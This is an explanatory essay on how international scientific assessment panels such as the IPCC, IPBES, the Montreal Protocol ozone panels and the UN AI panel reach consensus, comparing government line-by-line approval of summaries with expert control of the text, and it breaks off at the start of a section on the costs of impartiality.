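# How international scientific panels reach consensus, and what it does to the caution and speed of their reports

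## What scientific assessment bodies do, and what they mean by consensus

An international scientific assessment is a report in which a group of experts judges existing research on a question for policymakers, without doing new research. Governments have ordered such reports for decades. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) traces the model to a committee on atomic radiation that the United Nations set up in 1955. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) followed in 1988, a counterpart for biodiversity in 2012, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI panel) in 2025.

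All these bodies must get many people, often scientists from different disciplines and countries, to endorse one text. In some bodies, governments must accept the summary as well. So each body needs a way to settle the text and a rule about who can block it. Critics argue that the search for agreement makes the reports more cautious than the evidence warrants and later than policymakers need. Defenders answer that governments would ignore a report nobody had agreed on. To judge between them, one has to know what the experts' job is and whose agreement people mean by "consensus".

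### Assessment, research and advice

Assessment authors read existing research, decide which studies deserve weight, and state how far they support a conclusion, rather than adding new measurements, experiments or models. Governments asked the UN AI panel for assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" in the resolution that founded it, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). A scholar's review article does roughly the same thing, but an assessment is written for governments and usually checked by more people. The IPCC's governing principles (1998), for example, require both experts and governments to review its documents.

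Assessing science and advising on policy are different jobs, and the UN has had one AI body for each. The Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, which sat in 2023 and 2024, gave policy advice, including a recommendation to create a scientific panel. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the resulting panel, the panel will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy. The radiation committee has worked under a similar limit since the 1950s. Its members evaluate sources of radiation and their effects, and regulators elsewhere use the committee's findings to set safety standards.

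The usual wording of this limit is that an assessment should be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". The IPCC (2010) describes its goal in those words, and the General Assembly used nearly the same ones for AI. In practice, authors may describe the likely results of each available choice and how well a given policy has worked, but may not tell governments which choice to make. For example, they may write that a carbon tax at a certain level would cut emissions by about a fifth, but not that governments should adopt one.

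That is mostly easy to apply to a sentence about a tax, but harder to apply to findings that involve a judgement. Mahony's *Policy Relevance and Neutrality* traces one such case through three rounds of IPCC reports. The team writing a chapter of the 2001 report drew a diagram, soon nicknamed the "burning embers", whose colours deepened with temperature to show when different kinds of climate damage would set in. They meant it to help governments decide for themselves what counted as "dangerous" warming, the term in the UN climate treaty. A reviewer for the US government thought that even implying there was enough evidence for such a judgement came too close to prescription. Other reviewers thought the diagram put the danger too far off. In the next round, a US reviewer found the chapter verging on the "theological", while a German reviewer wanted it tied more closely to the 2°C limit that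 politicians had begun to discuss. In the third round, when governments met to approve the summary, the United Kingdom, with Slovenia's support, proposed removing the figure's dotted lines so that it would look scientifically neutral.

Mahony concludes that there is no universally accepted line between relevance and prescription, and that participants have to renegotiate it each time. This is unsurprising, since he writes from science and technology studies, a field whose scholars mostly start from the view that science and politics cannot be cleanly separated. But the reviewers' comments are still good evidence for his conclusion, because officials from two countries read the same chapter under the same rule and asked for opposite changes. If the rule cannot settle such cases, whoever controls the text decides them.

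### Six bodies compared

Governments have arranged that control in different ways. The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) is organised like the IPCC, under a plenary, which is a meeting of all member governments. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) produces the Global Environment Outlook, a series of reports on the state of the whole environment. Three panels assess the science, environmental effects and technology of ozone protection for the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against ozone-destroying chemicals. AI is covered by the UN panel and by the older *International AI Safety Report*, which began as a UK government commission to the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, announced at a summit in November 2023.

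| Body | Founded | Who appoints the experts | Who has the last word on the text | How often it reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC (climate) | 1988 | Its elected bureau, mostly from government nominations | Governments for the summary; authors for the chapters | Every six to seven years, with special reports in between |
| IPBES (biodiversity) | 2012 | Its Multidisciplinary Expert Panel, from nominations | Governments for the summary; authors for the chapters | About three years per assessment |
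| Global Environment Outlook | 1995 | UNEP, from nominations | In recent editions, governments for the summary; authors and UNEP for the rest | Irregularly: seven editions from 1997 to 2025 |
| Montreal Protocol panels (ozone) | 1989 | The treaty's parties appoint co-chairs, who recruit authors | Co-chairs and authors | At least every four years |
| International AI Safety Report | 2023 | The chair | The chair | About yearly: January 2025, February 2026 |
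| UN AI panel | 2025 | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The panel's 40 members | Yearly, with thematic briefs in between |

Governments can choose a panel's experts without having the power to edit their reports. Governments in the General Assembly appointed every member of the UN AI panel, but the United Nations says the panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval".

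Government approval may well slow reports, but the last two columns show that it cannot be the only thing that does. The ozone panels work to a four-year interval without government approval, while IPBES completes an assessment in about three years with it. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, connects the long cycles of the IPCC and IPBES with their layers of government and expert involvement. He adds that the long cycles leave time for extensive review of drafts.

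### Whose agreement?

People use the word "consensus" for at least three agreements, and a body can have any one of them without the others.

Most readers take "scientific consensus" to mean that experts agree on a finding, and even in this sense the word covers some variety of opinion. A volume from the National Academies Press describes a custom among scientists on a committee in which even members at the far ends of the range of opinion join in a "consensus truth" once the group has recognised the strongest evidence. Their names on the report show that they could accept the statement, though they might have written something stronger or weaker on their own.

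Governments can agree on a summary's wording in a line-by-line approval session, where delegates go through the text with the authors present and each sentence stands once no delegation still objects to it. A delegate who lets a sentence pass is accepting its wording, not making a scientific judgement. Agreement among experts did not lead to agreement among governments in an assessment of agricultural science that ran from 2005 to 2008. More than 400 experts produced reports favourable to agroecology and critical of industrial farming, but several major countries, including the United States, Canada and Australia, then rejected the result, as Velasco and colleagues recount.

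Finally, governments can agree on a schedule for reports, independent of their content. When the General Assembly founded the UN AI panel, it also decided that the panel would report every year at a particular diplomatic meeting, which took place in Geneva in July 2026. The Assembly appointed the panel's members only that February, and they published a report on 1 July. They called it preliminary, and the United Nations (2026) announced a first comprehensive report for 2027.

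Confusing these leads to wrong conclusions. A weak sentence in a government-approved summary may reflect the authors' doubts or the strongest wording that delegates would accept. A report may be late because the scientists were still arguing, or only because governments could not agree on a schedule.

### Decision rules

Each kind of agreement also needs a rule for deciding when a group has reached it.

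Unanimity requires every participant to say yes, but bodies that claim consensus usually follow a looser rule, under which a text passes if nobody maintains an objection. The United Nations describes the resolution that founded its AI panel as "adopted by consensus", while the General Assembly recorded it as "adopted without vote". States did not have to declare their support, as long as none insisted on opposing the resolution. The IPCC's principles require it to use "all best endeavours to reach consensus" on its reports and, where that fails, to explain the differing views and record them on request.

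A supermajority rule allows a text to pass despite a minority's objections. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed one while governments were still designing the UN AI panel. Under the proposal, an advisory council would aim for consensus on the final report but could approve it or amend its language by a two-thirds majority, with notes of dissent alongside. Governments included no decision rule in the resolution establishing the panel.

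The simplest arrangement is to let a chair decide. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which contains the procedures for the first International AI Safety Report, gives the chair final authority over the content, including the wording. A panel of government-nominated advisers comments on drafts, and the chair tries to bring them to consensus. If they can't agree, the chair decides, and members who still disagree may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

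The rule a panel uses to reach agreement can change its conclusion even when the experts and their evidence stay the same. In a hypothetical panel, nine experts are writing a sentence about some future harm. Two would accept nothing stronger than "possible", four would go as far as "likely", and three as far as "very likely". If everyone will accept a weaker word than their own, a unanimity rule gives "possible", because the two most reluctant members can block anything stronger. A two-thirds rule requires six members to agree, so it gives "likely", which seven would accept. A chair who decides alone could pick any of the three words.

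That reasoning depends heavily on everyone being willing to accept a weaker word. Suppose the three boldest members refuse to sign "possible" because they think it misleads the reader. Then no word on the scale can pass under unanimity or a rule of no sustained objection. The group has to drop the sentence or find a phrase vague enough for the boldest and most cautious members to interpret in their own way.

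The UN AI panel's standard does not exactly fit any of these rules. In the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the members declare a "broad consensus" and add that nobody is expected to endorse every point. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that readers cannot tell how much agreement counts as consensus or what happened to minority views.

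### Three ways to weaken a claim

Hedging is any weakening of a claim, and it comes in three forms. Suppose a fisheries assessment included this sentence: "Unless catches fall, the cod stock in this sea will collapse by 2040."

Authors can state their uncertainty, as in "Unless catches fall, the cod stock in this sea will likely collapse by 2040." In an IPCC report, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. It is part of the panel's calibrated language, a set of fixed terms each tied to a defined probability or level of confidence. Authors can also leave the claim out or make it vaguer, as in "Continued fishing could place cod under growing pressure in the coming decades."

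Someone planning a harbour can use the "likely" sentence, and someone checking in 2041 can compare it with what happened, though one case will not show whether the probability was right. The vague version can hardly be wrong, because it claims almost nothing. The omission is the hardest to catch, because a reader of the finished report would have to compare drafts to learn that there was ever a sentence about cod.

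A hedge can be accurate. If the authors think the chance of collapse is about 70%, "likely" is the right word and the original sentence was overconfident. A hedge is an understatement only when it makes the report weaker than the evidence, or the authors' own judgement, warrants. To show this, a critic needs independent evidence of what the authors believed or what the research supported, because an accurate report can also sound cautious.

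### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

A report can be accurate and free of understatement and still go unread. The usual explanation comes from *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002), a study of how scientific information reached decision makers in US water management, international agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries. It holds that the people who are supposed to use the information must see it as salient, credible and legitimate. Largely the same group gave the argument its best-known form in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003).

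An assessment is credible if its users find it scientifically plausible and technically adequate. Few users can check this themselves, so they rely on signs such as who took part and whether interested parties could have shaped the result. An assessment is salient if it is relevant to a decision its users actually face. Even good information is not salient if it comes too early or too late. An assessment is legitimate if its users believe the process was fair and took account of their concerns and circumstances.

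Cash and colleagues argue that each quality must reach a minimum level, and that more of one does not make up for too little of another. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, a large report of the 1990s, addressed questions that the parties to the biodiversity treaty were not asking, and they largely ignored it. The early IPCC's weak point was legitimacy, because participants from developing countries began to ask why so few of their scientists were involved.

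Attempts to raise one quality can also lower another. Involving officials helps experts ask the right questions, but outsiders may then suspect that politics has biased the answers. Excluding officials protects credibility but risks producing a report they can't use. Disagreement among the experts is also a problem, because opponents of a report's implications will cite any visible doubt to discredit the whole report. These trade-offs explain why people who all want useful reports can disagree about who should write them. The evidence for the trade-offs consists of case studies, mostly of regional and national systems, and does not show how large they are for a global panel.

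Some people argue that governments should approve the text, because they are more likely to act on findings whose wording they have accepted. Others would give independent experts the final say, arguing that negotiation with interested parties reduces trust and causes delay. A third group wants authors to publish their disagreements and probabilities, so that readers can see the range of judgement that a single agreed sentence would hide.

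## The case for having governments approve the text

The main argument for government approval is that a government that has approved a summary sentence by sentence will find it awkward to disown the findings later. Rajendra Pachauri, then chair of the IPCC, told a UN climate summit in 2009 that the world's governments had "approved of this report, and therefore have full ownership of its contents". De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* quotes both him and Chris Field and Vicente Barros, two former members of the panel's leadership, who called shared ownership a key contribution to the reports' influence. In Living on Earth's radio interview *US Leaves Top Climate Science Body*, the climate scientist Bill Hare described an early vision of the panel in which no government could walk away saying "I didn't know or I disagree", because they had all sat in one room and agreed.

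Supporters also say that approval improves the text. In a fact sheet, the IPCC (2024) describes the process as a dialogue between those who write a report and those who will use it, and says that it makes the summary's statements "as direct, clear and unambiguous as possible". De Pryck, who observed the panel's plenaries from 2014 to 2022, says that governments sometimes comment to protect their interests, but that most of their comments make the summary clearer and some give abstract sentences a much needed "reality check".

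John Houghton, another former member of the IPCC's leadership, went further. He wrote in 2007 that nobody had added or changed any wording in the summaries for political or ideological reasons. De Pryck notes that social scientists have increasingly challenged that claim, but the ownership argument doesn't depend on it. A government may feel more bound by a sentence it bargained over than by one it merely received, so some political influence on the wording is compatible with the argument and might even strengthen it.

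### From outline to final draft

Governments take part in almost every stage of an IPCC report, so on this view their ownership of it grows over years. One example is the first volume of the Sixth Assessment Report, on the physical science of climate change, published in August 2021.

Work on a report starts with a scoping meeting, where invited experts draft an outline. Governments, observer organisations (bodies that can attend IPCC sessions but have no vote on the text) and members of the panel's elected bureau nominate the participants. The plenary then decides whether to produce the report and agrees on its outline, schedule and budget. An outline contains little more than chapter titles and indicative bullet points, but delegates examine its wording closely because it guides what authors will write. Oil-producing countries have sometimes opposed the words "fossil fuel" even at this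 stage, according to De Pryck.

Governments approved the outline for the physical science volume in September 2017. Later that month the IPCC asked governments, observer organisations and bureau members to nominate authors, and the bureaus of its working groups (the three divisions that each produce one volume) chose from the list in January 2018. The procedures of the IPCC (2013) require them to aim for a range of scientific views and regions, a balance of men and women, and a mixture of newcomers and experienced authors. They chose 234 people from 64 countries, including 36 review editors, who check that the authors properly consider reviewers' comments but don't write chapters. About 41% of the 234 came from developing countries or economies in transition, and 63% had never worked on an IPCC report.

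Governments have no part in writing the chapters. This IPCC volume assesses about 14,000 publications, and its text went through several rounds of comments and revision.

| Draft under review | Who could comment | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| First draft of the report | Experts | 23,462 |
| Second draft of the report, with a first draft of the summary | Experts and governments | 51,387 |
| Later draft of the summary | Governments | 3,158 |

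Reviewers normally get eight weeks to comment on the first draft. Both reviewers and governments get at least eight weeks to comment on the second. Each government must combine its officials' comments into a single set. Authors have to answer every comment on the first two drafts in writing, and the IPCC publishes the answers, so outsiders can check how the authors handled a particular government's objection.

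The comments came from 1,891 individual experts and 47 governments, fewer than a quarter of the IPCC's 195 member countries. Pachauri's "all the governments of the world" is therefore somewhat overstated, since most governments own an IPCC report only in that they could have objected and did not.

### Approval, adoption and acceptance

The IPCC has three words for what governments do to a finished text, and they differ in how closely anyone has looked at it.

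Governments *approve* a summary for policymakers, which means agreeing on its wording line by line.

A synthesis report combines the findings of the three working groups. Governments *adopt* its longer part section by section, roughly a page or less at a time.

Delegates *accept* the chapters without discussing their wording. By accepting them, they agree that the chapters give "a comprehensive, objective and balanced view" of the subject. The IPCC must print on the cover that the working group accepted the report but did not approve it in detail.

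Governments therefore own, in Pachauri's sense, very little of the text. The physical science volume runs to about 2,500 pages, and governments approved about 30 of them. The lead authors remain responsible for the content of the rest.

The authors control the chapters, with one exception. After governments have accepted the chapters, the authors may still have to change them to be consistent with the newly approved summary, and must list these changes in writing. Wording that delegates settled in the last week can therefore end up in chapters that no delegate was allowed to edit. The IPCC's procedures also require consistency in the other direction, since they define an approved summary as one that is consistent with the facts in the full report.

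At IPBES, as at the IPCC, governments approve the summary line by line and accept the chapters. IPBES governments can send written comments between eight and two weeks before the plenary, which help the authors prepare their answers but do not lead to a new draft. Delegates to the IPCC's 2021 session, however, received a summary that the authors had already revised twice in response to comments. IPBES delegates therefore presumably have more left to settle at the plenary, although the authors have had some warning. The full IPBES plenary also approves the summary itself. In the IPCC, a working group approves it first, in a session open to every member government, and the full panel can then note disagreements but cannot change the text.

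Oweke points out that in both bodies the plenary also writes the rules of procedure. Governments have therefore decided how much power over the text to give themselves and how much to leave to the authors.

### Inside the session

The session that approved the physical science summary took place online because of the pandemic, from 26 July to 6 August 2021. About 300 delegates took part over 11 meeting days, many of them longer than 13 hours. Bansard, Eni-ibukun and Davenport (2021) describe the session in *Summary of the 54th Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*.

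Delegates first commented on a subsection in plenary. The authors then met separately to decide which requests they could meet, and returned with new wording. If some delegations were still unhappy, the discussion moved to a contact group, which is a formal side meeting, or a huddle, an informal one that the chair can call on the spot. In a normal year, people in a huddle stand at the back of the hall. Two government delegates chair each contact group, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and they must stay neutral. Once a smaller group agrees on a sentence, the sentence goes back to plenary and passes if nobody asks for the floor.

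The scientists have several advantages in these meetings. The working group's co-chairs, who are climate experts, are responsible for drafting the summary and also run the session. The authors can answer delegates' questions about the evidence immediately, and few delegates can contradict them. However, a small group of countries generally dominates the discussion. This may do little harm to the ownership argument if those countries are also the ones most likely to attack the report afterwards, since their agreement matters most.

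#### Can authors refuse?

Defenders of government approval say that a report's authors can stop governments from rewriting the science, which is an obvious worry. Live Science's *How are IPCC reports written*, for example, states that the authors "can veto any text that they consider to be inaccurate".

The IPCC's written rule on summaries is weaker than that. Under it, an approved summary must be consistent with the full report, and the coordinating lead authors, who head the chapter teams, "should be consulted" to ensure this, but they have no formal veto. In practice, authors have something close to one. According to De Pryck, governments generally cannot change a statement without the authors' consent, because doing so would expose the whole organisation to severe criticism. In 2021, Saudi Arabia objected to the word "unequivocally" in a sentence about human influence on the climate.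 The co-chair replied that it was a statement of fact, the authors agreed with her, and the word stayed.

Authors can also push back more bluntly, by threatening to resign. The philosopher John Broome, who worked on the Fifth Assessment, recalled a night when governments came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice. When the authors threatened to resign, the delegates became "suddenly more cooperative", and the two sides reached agreement the next day.

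Broome's story also shows that the ordinary veto does not let authors keep a sentence that the chapters support. They can reject an unsupported sentence because it would make the summary wrong, but a summary can leave out a true statement and still be consistent with the full report. If governments agree to delete such a statement, the authors have to persuade them to keep it or threaten to leave. Authors are also under pressure to accept wording they would not have chosen. The veto therefore protects readers fairly well against false statements, but much less well against vagueness and omissions.

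#### When agreement fails

On paper, a single government cannot stop a report. When consensus fails, the IPCC can record the differing views. Scientific differences go in the report itself, for instance in a footnote, while differences about policy or procedure go in the minutes of the session.

Few governments want a footnote in a famous document to name them as the one country that rejected a finding. De Pryck found that they usually ask to have their reservations recorded in the minutes, which fewer people read. In De Pryck's flowchart of the process, delegates can keep a sentence that only a few delegations still reject and note the disagreement, but they delete one that many reject.

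The IPCC also requires lead authors to record views that they cannot reconcile with the consensus but that are still "scientifically or technically valid", according to the rule quoted in conference slides published by ENSSER (2025), a European network of scientists. Delegates who think a summary sounds too certain can look in the chapters for such views and ask why the summary leaves them out.

### Do governments use what they approve?

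There is good evidence that IPCC reports influence policy. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the panel's timetable notes that the Fifth Assessment Report, published in 2013 and 2014, is credited with informing the 2015 Paris Agreement's main goal of holding warming well below 2°C and pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. The Sixth fed into the first global stocktake, a review of collective progress that the agreement requires every five years. *Politics of approval* describes how sentences and figures from the summaries also appear in ministers' speeches, news reports and negotiations.

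It is much harder to show that approval caused any of this. An IPCC report is also the work of hundreds of scientists who have read thousands of papers and answered tens of thousands of comments, and governments might have listened to it for that reason alone. There is no unapproved IPCC assessment to compare it with. Comparing how often negotiators quote the approved summary and the accepted chapters would not help much either, because people would quote a 30-page summary more often than 2,500 pages of chapters, whoever had approved them.

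The Paris goal is a weaker example than it looks. *No consensus on key messages from IPCC to UNFCCC* (Raman, 2014) reports that when governments met in late 2014 to approve the synthesis report of the Fifth Assessment, they could not agree on a text about the information relevant to the climate treaty's objective. They still adopted the Paris goal about a year later. Ownership may still have played a part, since they had approved the rest of the summary, but they had not agreed on the passage addressed most directly to the negotiators.

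Hare's account of the first stocktake suggests another explanation for the reports' influence. He told Carbon Brief that IPCC co-chairs and authors attended the workshops and pushed back when countries made bad arguments. A panel could gain influence this way, through experts who are present and know the evidence, even if governments didn't approve its text. Still, an author arguing with a delegate is probably better off if she can point to a sentence that the delegate's government accepted.

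Governments also use reports that they have not approved line by line. Their submissions to the same stocktake drew on UNEP's yearly reports on the gap between climate pledges and what is needed, updates from the International Energy Agency and an Oxfam analysis of climate finance. Hare thinks that IPCC reports still have a special standing as "the formal science" of the Paris Agreement, and that less robust sources would take their place if they were missing. If he is right, approval may do more to give a report official status than to get it used.

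Lawsuits should be the best place to see the effect of governments' ownership of the text. Campaigners who sue a government over its climate policy can point out that it agreed to the sentence they are quoting. De Pryck notes that civil society groups have begun to use the summaries as legal evidence, and relates this to the summaries' political status. This shows what campaigners expect to work, but evidence that approval made a difference would have to come from judgments in which a court gave a finding extra weight because the government had approved it, and not just because scientists had reached it.

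Perhaps the best evidence for the ownership argument is how hard governments fight over the text. A delegation that expected to ignore the summary would have little reason to spend 13 hours a day on its wording. It would also have little reason to dispute, as delegations now do, whether the next reports should appear before or after the second stocktake in 2028. De Pryck finds that governments are unlikely to accept statements that could compromise their positions in the climate negotiations. They evidently believe that somebody will hold them to what they approve. But this belief also gives them a reason to weaken a sentence before they approve it, and they may be willing to say less when approval binds them more.

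### Can a government disown what it approved?

In October 2018, the IPCC's member governments approved the summary of a special report on 1.5°C of warming. The United States did not block it, but then had a statement added to the minutes saying that its approval "should not be understood as U.S. endorsement of all of the findings". At the UN climate conference later that year, the United States joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a decision to "welcome" the report, because the four countries were concerned that others could use it to call for stricter action.

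The same administration approved the text and distanced itself from it in the same week. This is close to a direct test of the ownership argument, and the result counts against it. A defender could reply that the four countries disputed the verb "welcome", not the measured warming or the projected damage, and that approval may have helped to keep them from disputing those findings. That is possible, but it is a much smaller benefit than "full ownership".

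The United States went further on 7 January 2026, when President Trump ordered his government to withdraw from 66 international organisations. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), lists the IPCC, IPBES and the UN climate treaty. In practice, the government had already stopped taking part in the IPCC. E&E News' *The IPCC said humans cause climate change* reports that the administration had kept its delegation away from a planning meeting in China, ended its financial support and nominated no authors for the next reports.

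The withdrawal refutes the claim that no government can leave a process in which it has agreed to the findings. It neither strengthens nor weakens the more modest claim that a government will find it hard to reject the findings themselves, because the memorandum does not dispute any of them. The stated reason is that membership is "contrary to the interests of the United States". JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026) quotes the White House's objections, in a fact sheet, to "radical climate policies, global governance, and ideological programs". The list of organizations to leave also includes the International Cotton Advisory Committee and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group, so the withdrawal is hard to read as a judgment on particular sentences in a climate summary.

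The withdrawal does expose a gap in the argument, because governments change. Officials of the previous administration had approved the summaries of the Sixth Assessment between 2021 and 2023. Ownership lasts only if their successors feel bound by that approval, and the IPCC cannot make them feel bound. When a panel reports every six or seven years, the officials who approved one summary will often have left office before the next appears.

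Scientists who commented on the withdrawal treated approval as something valuable that the United States was giving up. In Rutgers Climate and Energy Institute's *President Trump Pulls U.S. Out of Global Climate Treaty*, Robert Kopp, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, said the country was "removing itself from the evidence base" that the world's nations share. David Obura, the chair of IPBES, called the news "deeply disappointing" and pointed out that the United States was a founding member, EnviroNews Nigeria (2026) reported.

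American scientists have mostly continued to participate without their government. An interviewee at a meeting of IPCC authors said nearly 50 Americans were there, in an interview SpaceDaily carried in December 2025. US observer organisations had nominated them, and philanthropies were paying for their travel. The next assessment could therefore have many American authors even if the US government does not take part in approving the text.

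The American government could also come back. The day after the announcement, the IPCC replied that participation is voluntary and open to all members of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization, "with or without a formal announcement". Its chair, Jim Skea, added that the panel still makes decisions by consensus among its member governments. The United States could therefore, it seems, send a delegation to the next approval session and object to any sentence without first rejoining.

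## The case for leaving the text to independent experts

Supporters of expert control would prefer that no delegation could object to a sentence. They think people believe a scientific finding when nobody with a stake in it could have edited it. Tucker and colleagues, who study AI policy at Umeå University in Sweden, argue that the UN AI panel's value comes from its independence, because without it the panel would be hard to tell apart from the many interest groups in the field. They describe line-by-line approval as the IPCC's "sharpest independence problem".

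Readers who know that oil-exporting countries had a chance to change a summary may discount it even if those countries changed nothing. This argument therefore does not depend on proof that governments have distorted the text.

There is some evidence that approval worries people who know the process. The InterAcademy Council, a body created by the world's science academies, reviewed the IPCC in *Climate change assessments* (2010), drawing on an open questionnaire. Respondents raised more concerns about line-by-line approval than about any other part of the process. Most agreed that governments' support was important, but many feared that delegates had political motives for reinterpreting the findings. The reviewers were less worried, partly because governments want different things and their pressures may cancel out.

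### The ozone panels

The Montreal Protocol's three panels are the best example of expert control over the text. Hundreds of researchers contribute to the scientific panel's reports, and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel studies whether other chemicals or methods could replace the chemicals the treaty controls.

Governments wrote these panels into the treaty. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer* quotes the article that requires the parties to review their controls at least every four years in light of the available evidence. Before each review, the parties must convene panels of experts, who have a year to report their conclusions. The parties can also request reports between reviews. Two of the panels recently answered a request about emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Plenary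 presentations*.

The parties appoint the 18 to 22 members of the technology panel from national nominations, for up to four years at a time. The panel's specialist committees, on subjects such as refrigeration and fire suppression, have about 20 members each, and their co-chairs choose most of those members. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel*, members take no instructions from governments, companies or campaign groups, and nobody who currently represents a party may serve. Members write their reports by consensus and must reflect minority views. The panel can attach comments to a committee's finished report but must pass the text to governments unchanged, apart from corrections the committee's co-chairs have agreed to.

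The treaty gives governments no part in settling the wording. A likely reason is that the parties meet every year to decide on the controls, so a government that dislikes a finding can oppose the policy that might follow from it. Delegates at an IPCC session have no climate policy to vote on, so the text is the only thing they can change.

The scientific panel is producing its current report without an approval session. According to a timetable from NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency, the chapter teams formed in early 2025, and outside experts reviewed one draft that autumn and another in April 2026. The panel met in Geneva in July to finalise the assessment (WMO, *Ozone Assessment Panel Meeting*, 2026). The full report is due at the end of December, about two years after work began. The IPCC's last physical science volume took three and a half years, although it covered a much larger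 subject than the ozone layer.

These experts don't need governments to approve their text, but many of them are not independent of governments. Two of the four co-chairs of the 2026 scientific assessment work for NOAA and NASA, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*. One declaration of interests published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat comes from a full-time employee of the US Environmental Protection Agency, who supports the country's move away from ozone-depleting substances. The technology panel's rules also allow members to work for companies with an interest in its subject, as long as they disclose it.

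People with a stake in the ozone reports help to write them, but as named experts who have to persuade their colleagues, whereas a delegation can hold up a sentence because of its instructions. But outsiders have to take this partly on trust, because the technology panel admits no observers to its meetings and keeps its drafts private.

### How much credit does the rule deserve?

The original treaty of 1987 required industrialised countries only to halve their use of CFCs, the best-known ozone-destroying chemicals. The panels' first reports came out in 1989, and the following year the parties agreed that those countries would stop using CFCs by 2000. After a second round of reports in 1991, they brought the date forward to 1996. Negotiators needed to know how much damage to expect and whether industry could manage without the chemicals, and the reports covered both. IISD, which reports on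 the talks, describes the panels as the foundation for the negotiations.

The results are impressive. Every country has ratified the ozone treaty, and ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to their level before the ozone hole. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* projects that, if current policies continue, ozone will return to 1980 levels by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

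It is not clear that the Montreal Protocol succeeded because governments kept out of the text of the ozone panels' reports. A small number of companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, announced in 1988 that it would stop. Most people could switch to a refrigerator or spray can without CFCs and not notice a difference. Richer countries paid into a fund to help poorer ones comply, and the treaty lets its parties tighten controls on a listed chemical without waiting for each country to ratify the change. Fossil fuels, by contrast, supply most of the world's energy, and several governments depend on selling them. If the IPCC had used the ozone panels' rules, it would still have faced the same opponents once it published.

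Separating the effect of the approval rule from the effect of the problem would require a long series of ozone reports that governments had approved, or of global climate assessments that they had not, and neither exists. The ozone record does show that governments will act on reports whose wording they never approved, so approval isn't necessary for influence. It doesn't show that approval would have made the ozone reports worse.

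The treaty also still has a loophole that now matters, despite good panels and willing governments. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) examines the treaty's exemption for substances that factories use as raw material for other chemicals. The exemption was based on the assumption that only 0.5% of this material would escape into the air.

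### The glacier error

Experts can also get things wrong on their own. One of the IPCC's most embarrassing mistakes appeared in a report chapter, where the authors control the text.

The 2007 assessment's volume on climate impacts said the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 was "very high" if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. It cited a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF, which had not gone through a journal's peer review. The sentence after this claim contradicted it, saying the glaciers would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year.

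The InterAcademy Council used the IPCC's record of review comments to trace how the passage survived. None of the six experts who reviewed the section in the first draft criticised it. On the second draft, one reviewer pointed out the contradiction between the two sentences, and the writing team noted, "Missed to clarify this one". Another reviewer, Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University, doubted that the claim held for the large glaciers of the Karakoram, in the west of the region, and cited research suggesting that they were expanding. The writing team noted that it had been unable to get the papers. The chapter's review editors let both answers pass.

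India gave one of the bluntest warnings, commenting on the draft summary that this was "a very drastic conclusion" and that the authors should either support it with a reference or delete it. The authors cut and reworded that part of the summary, and the date did not appear in the approved version, but it stayed in the chapter. India's comment suggests that governments can help accuracy as well as threaten it. That supports letting them comment on drafts, but does not obviously support giving them a veto. The Hindu adds that the InterAcademy Council's report also exposed weaknesses in India's own checking of IPCC drafts.

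The mistake became public in early 2010, soon after someone released climate scientists' private emails without permission. A Dutch government agency examined the 2007 report and concluded that its key findings were still valid, but polls in the United States and Britain showed public confidence in climate science had fallen. In March, the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council to review the panel's procedures. Scientific American counted this as at least the sixth review of the IPCC within a year.

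A committee of twelve experts, led by the economist Harold Shapiro, reported that August. They judged the IPCC's process successful overall but found that authors and review editors had not always followed the existing rules, and that some necessary rules were missing. The IPCC's member governments accepted most of the recommendations that October and finished implementing them in June 2012, according to the IPCC (2012).

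| What the reviewers criticised | What the IPCC changed | When |
|---|---|---|
| Authors had overlooked critical comments | A stronger review procedure | 2011 |
| Authors had handled sources without peer review poorly | Stricter rules on using them | November 2011 |
| Nobody had the authority to act between yearly plenaries | A new Executive Committee | May 2011 |
| Leaders and authors had no conflict-of-interest policy | A policy, followed by a disclosure form | May and November 2011 |
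| The chair could serve for two terms | A limit of one term for the chair, vice-chairs and co-chairs | 2011 |

Line-by-line approval remained in place. The reviewers had raised the possibility of approving summaries section by section, which they thought could save time and leave less room for political interference, but they formally recommended only that governments send written comments before the session.

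### What impartiality costs

Most of these changes were meant to protect the IPCC's reputation for impartiality. Other panels use similar devices, and each has a price.

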